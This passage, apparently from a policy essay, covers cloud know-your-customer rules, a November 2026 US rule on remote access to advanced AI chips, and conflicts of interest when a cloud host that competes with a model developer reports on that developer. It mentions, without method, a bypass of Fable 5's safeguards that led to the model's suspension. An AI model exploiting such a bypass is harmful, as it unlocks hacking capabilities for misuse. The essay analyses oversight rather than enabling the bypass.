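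Misuse of a finished model is even harder to detect from outside. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says such misuse is unlikely to use enough computing power to stand out. It suggests that hosts could automatically scan selected activity and keep logs only when a very precise filter flags something such as work on a pathogen. But this would require software to read customers' text, as Amazon's software already does with requests to Fable 5.1.

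The proposal also works poorly for companies that own their machines, such as Google, because they would be keeping records on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use, but these records would not be an independent check.

### The customer checks that never became law

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that, according to Blank Rome, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department bar some foreigners from American clouds. Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024) lists the information providers would have collected, including customers' names, nationalities, owners, payment details and internet addresses.

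The Department of Commerce has not put its proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rule for AI cloud services into force. The AGORA database of AI laws still lists it as a proposal, under *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reporting duty.

The US government focused instead on the companies that sell chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). From January 2026, companies that wanted to sell certain chips to China had to show that they checked customers and guarded against remote use (Baker McKenzie, 2026). But Chinese companies could still legally rent chips they were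 not allowed to buy. Tencent, for example, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026).

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The department restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It applies when a data centre outside the United States provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or 19 other countries. It binds exporters and resellers of the chips, as well as the data centre's operator, whatever the operator's nationality. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

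The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s exceed the limit. Tencent's 15,000 chips would total 45 times the limit. The limit also covers linked data centres that work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two such sites.

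Suppose a Malaysian operator wants to buy servers and rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer:

1. The seller must ask how the operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
2. The seller must also look further down the chain. If a Singapore start-up rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, that counts too.
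3. If the operator can't or won't answer, the department presumes that the seller knows the sale is prohibited, unless the seller can resolve the doubt.
4. Here the answer is a Chinese customer above the limit, so the seller needs a licence. The department decides case by case.

The operator may also need a licence for chips it has already installed if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the customer information they now need.

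The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports it.

The department had long told companies that providing computing power remotely was not an export. It now gets around this by regulating the chips instead of the service. When an operator starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, the department treats the change as a "transfer" that needs permission, even if no chip moves. WilmerHale doubts that the law clearly allows this, especially since the department had asked Congress for a law on remote access, which Congress has not passed.

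The department also claims that a related rule from 2023 has always covered chips exported for data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department has asked companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly to report themselves.

The rule also affects European hosts. A French host that buys Nvidia chips must be able to tell its supplier who owns its customers, in principle including the hospital. A host with a European owner therefore avoids many American orders but is still bound by American conditions on its chips.

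### What the rule will probably do

Chinese developers stand to lose a lot of computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models.

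The actual loss should be smaller than those shares because the department may grant some licences and recommender systems are exempt. Customers can also use shell companies to hide their identity or split their work among several hosts, and Tan notes that the department already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips.

Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States, because those chips are never exported. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* predicts that American hyperscalers will avoid the risk of serving them, particularly direct competitors. Tan suggests that Chinese companies have preferred data centres outside the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside it.

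Malaysia will probably suffer most among the countries that host these chips. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Data centres that serve Malaysian businesses or social media are less exposed.

The rule may also increase concentration. It requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent company and the supplier files monthly reports. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud provider can.

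Washington can enforce all this because nearly every advanced data centre needs American-designed chips. Enforcement doesn't depend on the hosts being few or American, although a smaller number would be easier to check.

### When the host is also a competitor

Heim and colleagues would make cloud providers a first line of detection for violations. But unlike a bank, which doesn't usually compete with the customers it reports, Amazon competes with Anthropic. It also hosts and sells Claude and owns part of Anthropic. In June, Amazon researchers wrote the report that led to the suspension of Fable 5.

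If officials come to see Claude as unsafe, Amazon gains as a competitor but loses as an investor and seller. Its loss is limited because a customer who gives up Fable 5 may choose another model on Bedrock and keep paying Amazon. A false alarm therefore costs Amazon much less than it costs Anthropic.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic could also lead it to keep quiet about a real danger, especially if reporting it would hurt a share price. Officials who rely on a cloud provider for warnings can't easily tell whether it is reporting too much or too little.

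Amazon has not explained how it handles this. Its spokesperson told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel" on security risks, and that Amazon doesn't share details of such talks. This suggests the government approached Amazon, but aicentral reported that Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury secretary. The spokesperson's answer also omits Amazon's stake and its own models.

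There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith. Other companies raised concerns too, and a host that finds a way around a model's safeguards should tell someone. But the government acted on a competitor's finding before anyone had settled how serious it was. An official told Fox Business that the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, while Anthropic's tests indicated that much weaker models could do the same things.

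Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such findings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The scale would make disputes more precise, but several of the companies writing it compete with one another.

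In 2024, Heim and colleagues acknowledged concerns about competition but expected their proposal to have little effect on it because it would apply only to very large customers. However, cloud providers compete most directly with those customers.

### Quick withdrawal against power over everyone's access

The safety argument for hosted models is that someone can switch them off. Fable 5 was offline within about nine hours of officials' first call to Anthropic. Nobody could have switched off an open-weight model, because thousands of people might already have had copies.

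This advantage is temporary because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Withdrawing a dangerous model therefore delays access to similar capabilities but doesn't prevent it permanently. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software.

Having few hosts was not essential in June either, because Anthropic itself withdrew the model. The hosts would matter more if a developer refused to act, or if someone stole the weights. They could also limit the use of a dangerous open-weight model by refusing access to the chips needed to run thousands of copies, though they couldn't stop a person from running one copy on a private server.

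The power to make a few hosts switch off a dangerous model could also be used against a harmless one, and a mistake would affect everyone at once. Governments may also use this power for other purposes. Tan reports that the Trump administration suspended some export controls partly in exchange for Chinese rare earths, and argues that simply having the authority to restrict clouds could serve as a bargaining tool. The November rule lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

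The power argument does not show that officials should always wait for a hearing. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, h the daily harm if a dangerous model stays on, and l the daily loss if a harmless one is off. Suspending the model first is better if:

p × h > (1 − p) × l

If the harm a suspension would prevent is a hundred times the loss from a mistaken one, officials need to be only about 1% sure that the suspension is justified. But the losses from a mistaken suspension grow every day, so the same reasoning supports a fast review afterwards. Officials also have an incentive to exaggerate the harm, because a higher estimate lowers the certainty they need, so someone else should check their evidence.

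### Who should check the controllers

Anthropic has called for a "durable, transparent process", written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. It did not say who would decide, what evidence the government would need, or how a developer could appeal. American export law is a poor basis for such a process because it exempts most decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and court review. Congress would have to write a new law, which could, for example, let officials suspend a model for a few days but require them to show the developer their evidence and persuade a judge before extending the suspension. Customers such as the hospital would also need notice, because they would have to move their work.

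Proposals for sharing control with allies are less developed. Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt the same duties for clouds, mainly so that developers can't move to a country with weaker rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes customer checks imposed by either governments or an international body. The University of Surrey's proposed access guarantees would protect allies more directly. None of these proposals would give Britain or France a say in whether an American order takes effect. Asking Britain's AI Security Institute for a second opinion would be a modest first step, since it had tested both models before their release.

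Independent audits have more support. The 2024 American proposal included outside audits of cloud providers, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect clouds' customer records, usage logs and system settings. The EU's proposed CADA would require yearly audits at its three higher levels.

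These audits would show whether a host knows its customers or protects their data, but not whether it treats competitors' models fairly. To judge that, an auditor would also have to see the host's safety tests of its own models. Anthropic tried the exploit from Amazon's report on a set of models that included none of Amazon's own. An auditor could ask whether Amazon ran the same test on its own models and whether it told the government the results.
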